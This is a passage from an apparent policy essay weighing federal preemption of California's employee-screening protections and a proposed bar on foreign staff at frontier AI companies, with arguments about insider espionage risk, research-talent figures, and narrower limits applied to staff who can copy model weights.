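Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Lyons wants it to override California's law so that technology companies can check employees for foreign influence. Just Security's narrower proposal would suspend only certain state procedures, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Supporters argue that legislators wrote these procedures for ordinary jobs, without considering foreign intelligence services.

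A single federal rule would save companies from working out whether each repeated check needs a new signature, and could let them use outside specialists more freely. But it would not achieve all the secrecy Lyons wants. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require a company to show an applicant an outside firm's report before rejecting them because of it. The Act's exception for national security investigations covers only government agencies, so Congress would have to amend the Act as well.

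Employees would lose the most if Congress removed the state protections without replacing them. Companies would also have an incentive to classify more jobs as sensitive, since they would then have less paperwork. Congress could limit this by applying the exemption only to people who can copy weights or switch off safeguards. It could also keep the duty to tell these people about adverse findings. A smaller change, taken from the 2019 California bill, would be to let one signature cover several years of checks. This would help with continuous vetting without hiding anything from staff.

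### Excluding foreign staff

Members of the administration floated a much simpler rule that would bar foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026.

Supporters of exclusion can argue that no private company can reliably tell which of its foreign staff a hostile state might coerce. Lyons, who does not propose a ban, told the Senate that Chinese citizens face prison under a 2017 intelligence law if they refuse to cooperate, and that officials also use family pressure and exit bans. An honest employee could pass every check and still face such a demand the next month. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, stressed how much an insider could reveal without stealing a model, such as a company's research plans and partners.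 Mint reported her warning about foreign nationals at AI companies, but the remarks it quoted did not call for a ban. Exclusion would also cost little to administer and need no secret files.

The harm from a ban on foreign persons would depend on how many researchers it covered. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That overstates how many a ban would exclude, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents and others are Americans who studied overseas. Just Security also cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Although a first degree in China does not establish citizenship, the figure suggests that a ban would exclude many skilled people.

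Some of them would take what they knew to competitors abroad. China already recruits AI researchers through government programmes, so after a ban it could gain researchers it would otherwise have had to persuade. Lyons told the Senate that attracting talented foreigners, including Chinese people, remained one of America's most decisive advantages.

A ban based on the export definition would also miss many insiders, including permanent residents such as Alfozan and American citizens such as Robert Hanssen. Extending it to permanent residents and refugees would conflict with section 1324b unless Congress changed the law or the government required the restriction. A company that relied on a ban might check its remaining staff less carefully.

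Excluding foreign persons would do much less harm if it applied only to the few people who make full copies of weights. A company could probably fill twenty such posts without foreign persons and let foreign researchers study its models through interfaces that never expose the weights. It would still have to vet those twenty for foreign contacts, because US citizens can also take foreign money.
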